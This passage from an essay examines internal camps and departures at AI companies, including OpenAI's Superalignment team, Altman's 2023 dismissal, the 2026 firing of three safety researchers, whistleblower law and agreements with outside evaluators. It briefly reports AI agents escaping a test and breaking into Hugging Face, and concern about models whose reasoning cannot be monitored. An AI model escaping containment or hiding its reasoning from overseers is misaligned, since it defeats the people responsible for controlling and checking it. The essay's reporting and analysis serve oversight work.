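The team had about 25 members left when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. Besides complaining about chips when he left, Leike thought the team had too little say over the company's work, according to Palazzolo (2024) in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name Again*.

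Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and set out a different view of safety. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and close cooperation between safety and capabilities work. Kahn noted that this put much more emphasis on testing the models then under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. This was a real disagreement about which safety research should get computing power. A manager could refuse Superalignment's requests, spend the compute on testing the next release, and sincerely believe this was the safer choice.

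### How a broken promise makes a camp

Every team in an AI company wants more chips, and managers refuse most of them at some point, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of what managers care about. It is much stronger evidence if they had promised the team more chips.

Suppose a researcher is 80% confident that the leadership means to keep its word, which is odds of 4 to 1. Sincere leaders would still refuse a given request 30% of the time, because chips are scarce. Insincere leaders would refuse 90% of the time. A refusal is therefore three times as likely if the leaders are insincere, so each one divides the odds by three. The researcher's confidence falls from 80% to 57% after one refusal, 31% after two and 13% after three.

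This researcher may be wrong despite reasoning correctly. If one unexpected shortage caused all three refusals, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three, and the researcher's confidence should have stayed near 57%. Managers who know about the shortage can prevent this mistake by explaining the shortage. If they instead say the promise was never realistic, they confirm the researcher's suspicion.

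A broken promise also affects everyone on a team at once. The members of Superalignment already shared a job and, presumably, similar beliefs about the danger. Now they shared a grievance, and the people who had the chips worked close by. In the terms of faultline research, the grievance was one more difference that lined up with the others, and unequal treatment is a classic trigger of conflict. People in this position tend to reinterpret the past as well. Leike told the New Yorker that the 20% promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which is a judgment about why OpenAI made it.

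A smaller promise would probably have done less harm. If OpenAI had offered 3% of its compute each year, said who would measure it, and kept the promise, the team would have had more compute than it apparently got and much less reason to be suspicious.

By the time it closed, the Superalignment team seems to have been a camp, meaning a group with a shared grievance and an opponent in mind. It is much less clear that it was a faction. The only decisions on record here concern the team's own work, and asking for chips was part of its job. No one reported that its members rejected a good offer because of who made it, but as far as is known, nobody made them such an offer.

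### Three explanations of the dismissal

People who were there, or who have studied the events, have explained the dismissal as a clash over safety and speed, as distrust of Altman's candor, and as a contest for control. The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Who should oppose Altman | When the board should act | What should follow his return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and speed | Safety-focused staff and directors | After a dispute about a model or a launch | Safety work loses resources and influence |
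| Distrust of his candor | People who deal with him closely, whatever they think about risk | When enough complaints have piled up | Similar complaints continue |
| Contest for control | People who stand to gain power or lose it | When they have the votes | The winners decide who sits on the board |

#### Safety and speed

The day after Altman's dismissal, Fortune (2023) reported that he and Sutskever had disagreed over how quickly to commercialize AI and how to limit the harm it might do, which was the natural explanation at the time. A later book, as summarized by Fortune (2025), similarly said that ChatGPT's success set off a rush for funding that the safety-minded Sutskever could no longer control.

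WilmerHale rejected this explanation. After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, the firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This finding calls for some caution because OpenAI published only a summary, and the two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. But Toner and McCauley, who lost their board seats and had little to gain from protecting Altman, described the problem in much the same way. They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

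The staff letter against the board is hard to reconcile with the view that the dispute was about safety. Only 23 employees didn't sign it. The Superalignment team alone still had about 25 members when it closed, and OpenAI had other safety teams. So unless OpenAI had very few safety-focused staff in November 2023, most of them signed the letter, even though the board was supposedly defending their side.

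Sutskever's own conduct also fits this explanation poorly. On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy about it", while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He might have welcomed the idea if caution had been his main concern. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

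Still, safety was relevant, because the directors probably saw candor as a safety question. A part-time director can't inspect a model and mostly has to rely on what the chief executive reports. McCauley testified that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when the stakes for safety were about to get "a lot higher". Murati testified that Altman had told her something untrue about whether a model needed a safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

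The events after Altman's return also fit this explanation well. OpenAI didn't give the safety team its chips and then dissolved the team. Rosie Campbell, who worked on another OpenAI safety team, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones and that the company also dissolved her team later in 2024.

#### Distrust of one leader's candor

Toner testified that Altman's dismissal had "no single cause" but resulted from "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns". Sutskever began his memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed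 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Some of the episodes behind these charges are fairly ordinary office politics. Sutskever's memo had a section on "pitting people against each other". According to his deposition, Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another episode, years earlier, Dario Amodei wanted to run all of research and have Brockman fired, and Altman neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. (Sutskever thought Altman should have rejected them outright.)

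This kind of conduct can create factions among people who have no quarrel of their own. A chief executive might tell the head of product that a launch will go ahead in June, and tell the head of safety that nothing will launch before the tests are finished. If the tests are unfinished in June, each will think the other has broken an agreement. They may well conclude that product people are reckless, or that safety people are obstructive, when the chief executive had given them different answers.

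The best argument for this explanation is that it applies to people who disagreed about other things. Murati, who ran product as well as research, took part in refusing chips to Superalignment, which Sutskever co-led, yet both gave much the same account of Altman. Amodei, who left in 2020, wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", according to the New Yorker. The explanation also fits the board's choice of Murati as interim chief executive, because directors who wanted to slow OpenAI down would probably not have chosen the executive who ran its products.

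However, these witnesses are less independent than they look. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He also took her word for the claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, a startup investor, for similar behavior. She had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He didn't speak to several other people named in the memo either, and said that this "didn't occur" to him. He said he has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Because the memo relied partly on Murati, her testimony is not fully independent support for it. Toner and McCauley had their own dealings with Altman, so their testimony is a more useful check.

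Altman denies the charge. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", he told the jury in May 2026. He has also disputed accounts of particular episodes. Amodei's notes describe a meeting at which Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of plotting a coup, then denied having said so. Altman told the New Yorker that he had accused them only of "political behavior". WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, but concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

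Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that the two of them had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Yet she testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that she pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully. OpenAI, she said, was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". These positions can be consistent, because a person can think that a leader is deceptive and also that the company will not survive without him. Distrust explains why people complained about Altman, but not whether they would choose to remove him once they saw the consequences.

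#### A contest for control

On this view, the dismissal was a struggle over who would run OpenAI, and both sides had been preparing for it. Altman and Brockman reportedly described events this way to staff when they spoke of a coup. OpenAI's lawyer took a similar line when questioning Sutskever about his long wait for a friendlier board and the talks with Anthropic.

The timing fits well. Nobody has pointed to a launch or a newly discovered lie in November 2023 that would explain why the board acted then, but the number of directors had changed. The secrecy fits too. Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing message, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

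Altman also took part in the conflict. In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever found this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at least at one point supported her removal. If she had left, the votes against Altman would have fallen to three on a board of five, a bare majority. The New Yorker also described an older pact in which Altman promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both asked him to. Directors learned of it later and worried that he had in effect appointed his own board. Brockman called the arrangement informal and "purely altruistic".

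A contest for control doesn't fully explain the motives, though, because nobody who voted for the dismissal took power for themselves. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. They gave the top job to Murati, who wanted Altman to stay, and then considered giving it to a competitor. Sutskever may have had a personal stake, since the dispute involving Pachocki concerned his own position in research, but he gave up within days, which would be odd for someone who had waited a year to take over.

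#### Weighing the three

Distrust best explains why these four people voted together. They were hardly a faction, since Sutskever had little contact with Toner or McCauley during 2023, had been willing to see Toner leave a few weeks before the vote, and disagreed with the others about Anthropic within a day of it. The contest for control explains when they acted, and Microsoft's offer and the staff's threat to leave explain why they lost. The clash over safety and speed explains only a little of what happened in November 2023, but a good deal of what happened in the following six months.

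A rule that balances safety-focused and capabilities-focused directors would have done little to prevent Altman's dismissal, because the four directors who voted to remove him weren't divided from him mainly over safety and capabilities. Giving executives and directors the same written record of decisions would have helped more, because they could have checked what Altman had told the others.

### Google, Meta and the limits of the record

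Two well-known disputes at other companies were about different issues. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, lost her job after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the names of Google employees off it. She set conditions for staying, which Google treated as a resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents outside the company.

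About 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter. That was more than three times the number who signed the letter at OpenAI, but only about 2% of Google's staff, and no investor had offered to hire them all. Neither Gebru nor Mitchell returned. The dispute was more about who controls what researchers publish and how Google treated its Black and female employees than about how fast to build AI.

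At Meta the division had even less to do with safety. In June 2025 the company moved its AI work into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. It recruited researchers from competitors with very large pay packages. In October it cut about 600 jobs in the organization, including some at its long-standing research lab, FAIR, but spared the newest group. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, announced his departure the following month. LeCun thinks that large language models are a dead end and has long dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. Differences in length of service, pay and beliefs about research seem to have divided the same groups at Meta, without any need for a disagreement about catastrophic risk.

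Neither dispute has produced sworn testimony comparable to that about OpenAI, so most of what is known about such conflicts comes from one company, and much of it from one lawsuit. The witnesses also have their own interests. Murati and Sutskever both founded AI companies after leaving, which gives them a reason to think poorly of their former employer. But Sutskever still has a financial stake in OpenAI, which he said has increased since he left, and he believes OpenAI is probably paying his legal fees.

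Musk's lawsuit also shaped the record. It was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, so the lawyers asked a lot about Altman's honesty and very little about how ordinary researchers got along. The evidence about the hundreds of employees below the top executives is still mostly a letter, some public posts and a handful of anonymous interviews.

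## How departures and dismissals change the balance

Most of the people who lost the big arguments at OpenAI no longer work there. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a member who thinks an organization is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. The book grew out of his attempt to explain why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even after trucks began taking their business. He argued that the customers who minded bad service most had switched to trucks first, so the railways had lost the people most likely to keep complaining until service improved.

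The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to people they might lose, but employees lose this leverage once they leave. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed getting countries to compete to fund it. Mowshowitz quotes the New Yorker's report that they abandoned the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a policy adviser at the time, thought losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of causing a war between great powers. Brockman says he wasn't serious about the plan.

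### The sorting effect

Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees are safety-focused. If 14 of them leave and nobody replaces them, 16 of the remaining 86 are safety-focused, so their share falls from 30% to about 19%.

The change is larger if the most worried people leave first. Suppose the 14 who leave put the chance of a catastrophe at 40%, the 16 who stay put it at 15%, and the other 70 employees put it at 2%. The departures lower the staff's average estimate from 9.4% to 4.4%, although nobody has changed their mind.

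The 16 also lose allies. If the company picks five employees at random to review a launch, the chance that at least two of them are safety-focused falls from 47% to 23%. This matters because objecting alone is hard. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer much less often when even one other person disagreed.

A competitor may gain the staff the company loses. If the 14 join a company with 50 employees, 20 of them safety-focused, the safety-focused share there rises from 40% to 53%. Safety-focused staff are then a small minority at the first company and a narrow majority at the second, and group polarization may push the two companies' views further apart.

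### Who left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, tried to change the company from within before he left. In 2019, when Microsoft was about to invest, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand concerned the merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that was close to building AI as capable as people. Altman agreed, but Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. In the New Yorker's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, Altman denied that this provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman doesn't remember the exchange. In 2020 Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left to found Anthropic.

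A second wave of departures followed the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left, two of whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking. Four of the eight (Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike) appear not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. About a sixth of the 23 employees who didn't sign therefore seem to have left within six months. This suggests that they were more likely to leave than employees who signed, though there is no comparable figure for those who did.

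More people left over the summer. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on long-term safety remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". He also warned those who stayed about groupthink, since what counts as reasonable at a company depends on what the majority thinks and what people have an incentive to believe.

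This is one former employee's estimate. Thirty people were about 4% of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, so losing half of them barely changed the makeup of the whole company. It probably mattered much more in the few meetings where those who left used to speak.

OpenAI still had employees who were worried about safety after the departures. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter in favor of slowing down, or "pacing", the most advanced AI development. Nearly 400 of them worked at OpenAI, according to three former researchers there cited in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. A company can hire new people who care about safety, and people who weren't worried in 2024 may become worried as models get more capable.

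### From colleagues to competitors

Many of those who left kept building AI. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took safety research jobs at Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever started a company to develop safe superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Mira Murati also founded an AI company. The New Yorker reported that the investor Josh Kushner, a close ally of Altman, then called her and said former colleagues saw her as an "enemy". Kushner said this account lacked full context.

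Elon Musk left OpenAI in 2018, started a competitor, xAI, and sued OpenAI in 2024. He wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and that the judge agreed. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. The lawsuit gave Musk a way to object after leaving, but it was slow, and OpenAI could easily dismiss it as a competitor's complaint.

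When a disagreement within one company becomes a disagreement between two, different factors decide the outcome. Suppose half of a company's staff want two months of testing before it releases a new kind of model, and the other half want ten. Inside one company they might settle on six. If the cautious half leave and start their own company, they can test for ten months, but their old employer will release the first such model after two. The cautious company also loses customers every month it lags behind, so it may cut its testing to five months. It can then sincerely argue that its model adds little to the existing danger.

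Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to race because someone less careful would otherwise win, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

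Coxon worked on capabilities, so his departure took a worried person out of the part of the company where safety-focused staff are probably rarest. But his posts accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. That month Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for a slowdown.

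Hirschman recognized this pattern late in life. In a 1993 essay on East Germany, he wrote that the flight of thousands of citizens in 1989 had helped set off mass protests among those who stayed. Exit had strengthened voice, instead of weakening it as on the Nigerian railways. It's hard to know how much Coxon's exit did by itself, though, because a break-in that July had already alarmed many other people. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, describes the break-in as one reason for the resignation.

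### The dismissals of October 2026

Employers can also choose who leaves. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. He and Korbak had earlier led a paper on the chain of thought, the notes that many models write while they work on a problem. People can read these notes to catch a model misbehaving, and Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that hide them. Wang, a program manager, came up with the term "pacing", according to the three.

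The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, the news site The Information published an article claiming that a new technique made OpenAI's latest model more powerful but its thinking less transparent. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

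#### The researchers' account

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three published a four-page letter on October 8. They denied leaking to The Information and say they have never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt also denies leaking.

By their accounts, OpenAI gave them different reasons for the firings. Korbak said managers told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He called the firing "pretextual". According to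 the letter, he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, quoted in Financial Express, the company had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. She said she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

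In the letter, the three researchers recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, keep its models' reasoning readable, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

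#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that the Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had also uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never fired anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, must keep models monitorable, said they were finalizing contracts with outside assessors, and praised the three for their willingness to speak up.

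OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access itself. The company generally keeps employment matters private and didn't think a public exchange would resolve anything.

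#### What is not publicly known

OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They wanted answers by November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

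Some of the evidence favors OpenAI. All three researchers publicly criticized its direction in early September and kept their jobs for weeks afterwards. Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Hundreds of employees were also on record in favor of pacing, so if OpenAI had wanted to get rid of its critics, it would have had many others to fire.

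Even proof that the three broke a rule wouldn't settle the matter. Korbak said that people throughout Silicon Valley consider disappearing messages basic good security. If so, many employees probably use them, and a company could choose to enforce a widely ignored rule only against people it wants to remove. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated others who did the same things, and that isn't public.

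The dispute also doesn't divide neatly into two camps, because people who worked on safety were on both sides. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep METR away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

OpenAI has had similar disputes before. It fired Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says he got an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. In January 2026 the company fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch a few weeks earlier. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

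An unexplained dismissal can discourage people even if it was justified. A colleague who can't tell which account is true may well decide it's safer not to talk to an outside evaluator at all. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had already said they were afraid to talk to one. He is not a neutral source, but their fear would be reasonable.

### Making it cheaper to object

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have barred him from criticizing the company for life. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Few people would take that risk, since even a 10% chance of losing the money would mean an expected loss of nearly $200,000.

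The obvious remedy is to forbid companies from making vested shares depend on silence. Unvested shares are harder to deal with. If employees would lose a lot of money by leaving, worried ones may stay, which limits sorting, but they will also be more afraid of being fired. Faster vesting lets people speak more freely but also makes it easier for them to leave. A company could avoid some of this trade-off by letting employees keep vesting for a year if it fires them soon after a safety report, unless an independent reviewer finds a good reason for the dismissal.

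Employees also need someone to report to. Transformer noted that the 2024 inquiry into Altman reportedly gave staff no confidential way to share what they knew. A reporting channel is also of little use if the people who receive reports can ignore them. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. A report that also went to a board committee would have been harder to ignore.

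#### California law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. It also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to keep anyone who uses it informed.

However, the law covers few people and few dangers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final version protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't qualify. A danger counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. To be protected, an employee who expects a flaw to injure 20 people and cost $200 million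 would have to show that the company was also breaking the law.

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to act. It does not list outside researchers like Greenblatt, so it would probably not have protected the October conversations at issue even if the researchers' account is entirely true.

#### Federal proposals

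No federal law specifically protects AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not it is illegal. Government employees have had protection under the same standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak.

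The AI whistleblower bill was still pending in November 2026, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it without a formal vote (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress hadn't passed the defense bill by mid-November either (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Any bill that doesn't pass by early January lapses. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

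Another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, includes whistleblower protections. But it would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Depending on the final wording, employees in California might gain federal protection but lose some state protection.

### Secrets and outside evaluators

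AI companies have good reasons for secrecy. A leaked design can save a competitor or a foreign government months of work, and the recipient may be less careful. Secrecy can also protect safety directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's article "confused" but also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If executives expect safety researchers to leak, they will stop sharing information with them, and the researchers will know much less about decisions they might oppose.

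This is a good argument against letting every employee decide what to share. But vague rules don't protect secrets very well either, because a careless employee may share too much. A careful one shares nothing, even what the company would have been happy for an evaluator to know. Clear rules on outside evaluators could therefore help both the company and its critics.

In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It told its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures (the models' internal designs), which it thought were likely to leak. Employees can follow that rule without guessing what they may share. But it might not have helped Balesni much, because he was concerned that some architectures make a model's reasoning unreadable, and the rule bars employees from discussing architectures.

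OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

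That last rule gives the company a lot of control over what employees can tell the public through an evaluator. Still, a public note that OpenAI had refused to confirm something would be embarrassing, which gives the company a reason not to refuse. Mowshowitz also argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Would separate companies get along better?

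Some people might welcome these departures. If two camps can't agree, each can build its own company instead of spending years fighting over chips and launch dates. The economist Charles Tiebout argued similarly in 1956 that people who disagree about taxes and schools can move to towns that suit them, and then have much less to argue about.

Examples from AI companies give this view some support. Amodei and Altman no longer have to run a company together. Leike could continue his research elsewhere after OpenAI closed his team. Anthropic can also show that a precaution is practical, which makes it harder for other companies to refuse it. Altman's September pledge on outside evaluators followed Anthropic's, and Amodei probably could not have achieved as much by arguing for it inside OpenAI.

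But Anthropic, which began as the cautious side of a split, now has its own disagreements about speed, as Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply show. Dividing a country doesn't reliably bring peace either. In 2000 the political scientist Nicholas Sambanis found that partition after an ethnic civil war did little to prevent another war, although Thomas Chapman and Philip Roeder reached a more favorable conclusion about partition in 2007.

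Tiebout's argument also works only if a town's decisions mostly affect the people who live there. Someone who moves away from a town with bad schools escapes the schools, but a researcher who leaves a reckless AI company is in as much danger from its models as before. Hirschman saw that this could be a reason to stay and object, but he also saw how that reasoning could go wrong. His example was American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government because they thought things would be even worse without them, a reason that seemed more convincing as things got worse.

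## Pooled votes that make each camp need the other

When people stay in a company and object, the other side still needs a reason to listen. Donald Horowitz, who favored second-choice votes in divided countries, thought appeals to good will were a weak reason. In *Electoral Systems in Divided Societies* (Lal and Larmour, 1997), a book about Fiji's constitution, he argued that leaders moderate when it helps them win, whatever they think of the other side. A good voting rule therefore makes leaders depend partly on votes from outside their own group, which Horowitz called vote pooling.

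### Why the deal has to come before the vote

Suppose 60% of a country belongs to one ethnic group and 40% to another, and everyone votes for their own group's party. The smaller group loses every election. The larger group could offer it 40% of the cabinet, but Horowitz thought such offers usually disappoint. The majority party didn't need the minority's votes to win, so it can ignore the minority's ministers.

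Coalitions that form after an election have the same weakness. If five ethnic parties each hold 20% of the seats, any three can govern together even if none of them sought votes outside its own group. Horowitz found that such coalitions often broke up over the first divisive issue. Vote pooling forces compromise before the election, because candidates must offer the other group's voters something to get their support.

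Nigeria tried a version of this in 1979. To become president, a candidate needed the most votes nationally and at least 25% of the vote in at least two-thirds of the 19 states. Ethnic groups were concentrated in different states, so nobody could win with the support of only one group. But Nigeria elected its legislature without such a rule, and a military coup ended the system in 1983.

In Malaysia, a Malay party and a Chinese party exchanged votes in mixed districts after independence. Horowitz believed their compromises saved the country from severe violence for more than 15 years. Later boundary changes left fewer mixed districts, and the cooperation weakened.

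He concluded that vote pooling needs several parties, so that none can govern alone, and districts that mix the groups. It also needs a strong electoral incentive, such as requiring the winner to have a majority.

### The alternative vote

Horowitz preferred the alternative vote, which Americans call ranked-choice or instant-runoff voting. Voters rank the candidates. If nobody has more than half of the first choices, the candidate with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots moves to the next choice marked on it. This repeats until someone has a majority.

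Horowitz imagined how this might work in Sri Lanka, which elects its president by a similar method. Two candidates from the Sinhalese majority expect 40% and 35% of first choices, and a candidate from the Tamil minority expects 10% to 12%. The leading Sinhalese candidate asks the Tamil candidate to recommend him as a second choice. The Tamil candidate replies that his supporters won't follow this advice unless they are offered something, and the two candidates start discussing policy. The other Sinhalese candidate then courts voters who dislike the deal, which limits how much the first can concede. Horowitz therefore expected that parties would often benefit from moderation, but not that every party would become moderate.

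The same bargaining could happen in a company. Suppose 100 staff elect the chair of a release committee, and the candidates are a capabilities hardliner, a moderate and a safety candidate. The staff rank them in one of three ways:

| Ranking | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Hardliner, moderate, safety | 44 | 44 |
| Moderate, hardliner, safety | 30 | 26 |
| Safety, moderate, hardliner | 26 | 30 |

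In case one, the safety candidate comes last and drops out. All 26 of that candidate's ballots move to the moderate, who beats the hardliner 56 to 44. If the chair had gone to the candidate with the most first choices, the hardliner would have won.

The hardliner also has a reason to soften. If seven of the 26 safety supporters ranked the hardliner second instead of the moderate, the hardliner would win 51 to 49. The hardliner might persuade them by promising extra testing, and the moderate would then have to match the promise.

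In case two, the only change is that four people move from the moderate to the safety candidate. The moderate now comes last, with 26 first choices, and those ballots move to the hardliner, who beats the safety candidate 70 to 30. Yet a majority prefers the moderate to either rival, by 56 to 44 against the hardliner and by 70 to 30 against the safety candidate.

The safety camp gained four first choices and, as a result, got the chair it wanted least. It also lost its bargaining power. Its candidate stays in until the end, so nobody counts its supporters' second choices, and the hardliner has no reason to promise them anything.

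A different way of counting the same ballots avoids this problem. It compares the candidates two at a time and elects whoever beats each of the others, as the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in the 18th century. Under this rule, the moderate wins in both cases. But the rule needs a backup, because sometimes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Papua New Guinea's three elections

Papua New Guinea used the alternative vote in 1964, 1968 and 1972, when Australia still governed it. The country has more than 800 languages and several thousand clans, and most people gave their first choice to a candidate from their own clan. Benjamin Reilly's chapter in *Electoral Systems in Divided Societies* describes how candidates adapted. Bill Bloomfield, who had no strong local base, had his speeches translated and told voters who preferred someone else to "give me number two". He won after the preferences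 of seven other candidates were counted.

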